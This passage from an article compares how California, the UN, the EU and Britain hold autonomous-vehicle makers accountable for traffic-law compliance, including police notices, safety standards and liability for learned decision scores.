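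Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. The DMV then reviews the incident and can limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area when public safety requires it. In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, an official named Groveman describes the manufacturer as "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

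### The UN and EU rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One version is a binding UN regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. The other is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose to put into their own law.

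The binding version isn't in force yet. Under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Like the British draft, it sets no single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the work said it relies more on the safety case, company safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

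The UN rules require cars to obey traffic law, and experts have also had to consider how far a car may inconvenience others while doing so. In April 2026 Britain proposed changing the draft guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The new wording would let a car take part in normal traffic even when others have to adjust their speed, for example while it waits at an unprotected turn. It would not let the car break traffic rules. The proposal resembles the argument behind RSS that a careful driver sometimes makes other people adjust.

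In the EU, a binding European Commission regulation already requires a fully automated vehicle to follow the traffic rules of the country it is in and to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow. These duties conflict at a left turn where creeping forward is illegal. The regulation has no exception for local custom, so the car probably has to keep traffic moving only in ways the traffic rules allow. But the regulation gives the highest priority to protecting human life, which could justify breaking a traffic rule in an emergency.

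Under EU rules, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful and competent human driving and the state of the technology, and the approval authority assesses the result. This is practical, because no authority could write a criterion for every intersection. But the company choosing the threshold for a learned score benefits from setting it low, so the authority would need to examine how the company chose it, including who the raters were.

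### Who decides, and who answers for a mistake

| | Britain | California | EU | Draft UN regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Careful and competent human drivers | Vehicle code and a safety case | No more risk than comparable manual driving | Competent and careful human driver |
| Room to break a traffic rule | Acceptably low risk of infractions | When safety requires it | No general exception | Must obey traffic law |
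| Who approves the car | Transport secretary | DMV | Approval authority | Approval authority |
| Who must keep it compliant | Authorised company | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |

An officer's hand signal is the clearest case in which a car should go against a traffic light. The EU regulation requires cars to interact safely with law enforcement, and the British draft includes responding to instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials. A developer therefore doesn't need a learned score to justify obeying an officer, though the car will probably need learned perception to recognise one.

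Informal customs have much less legal support. Under these rules, a developer cannot defend an unlawful turn by showing that local drivers usually make it or that raters liked it. Where the law leaves a choice, such as how far forward to wait in a British box junction, a learned criterion can help the car choose.

If a score trained on people's ratings or recordings leads a car to make an unlawful turn, the company, not the people who supplied the data, has to explain and correct it. In California, the company has three days to respond to the police notice. If the car used a written rule, engineers can start by looking up the condition that let it go, but with a learned score they have to work out why that turn scored higher than the alternatives. They may also need to retrain the model and repeat its validation before they can show that the car won't make the same mistake again.
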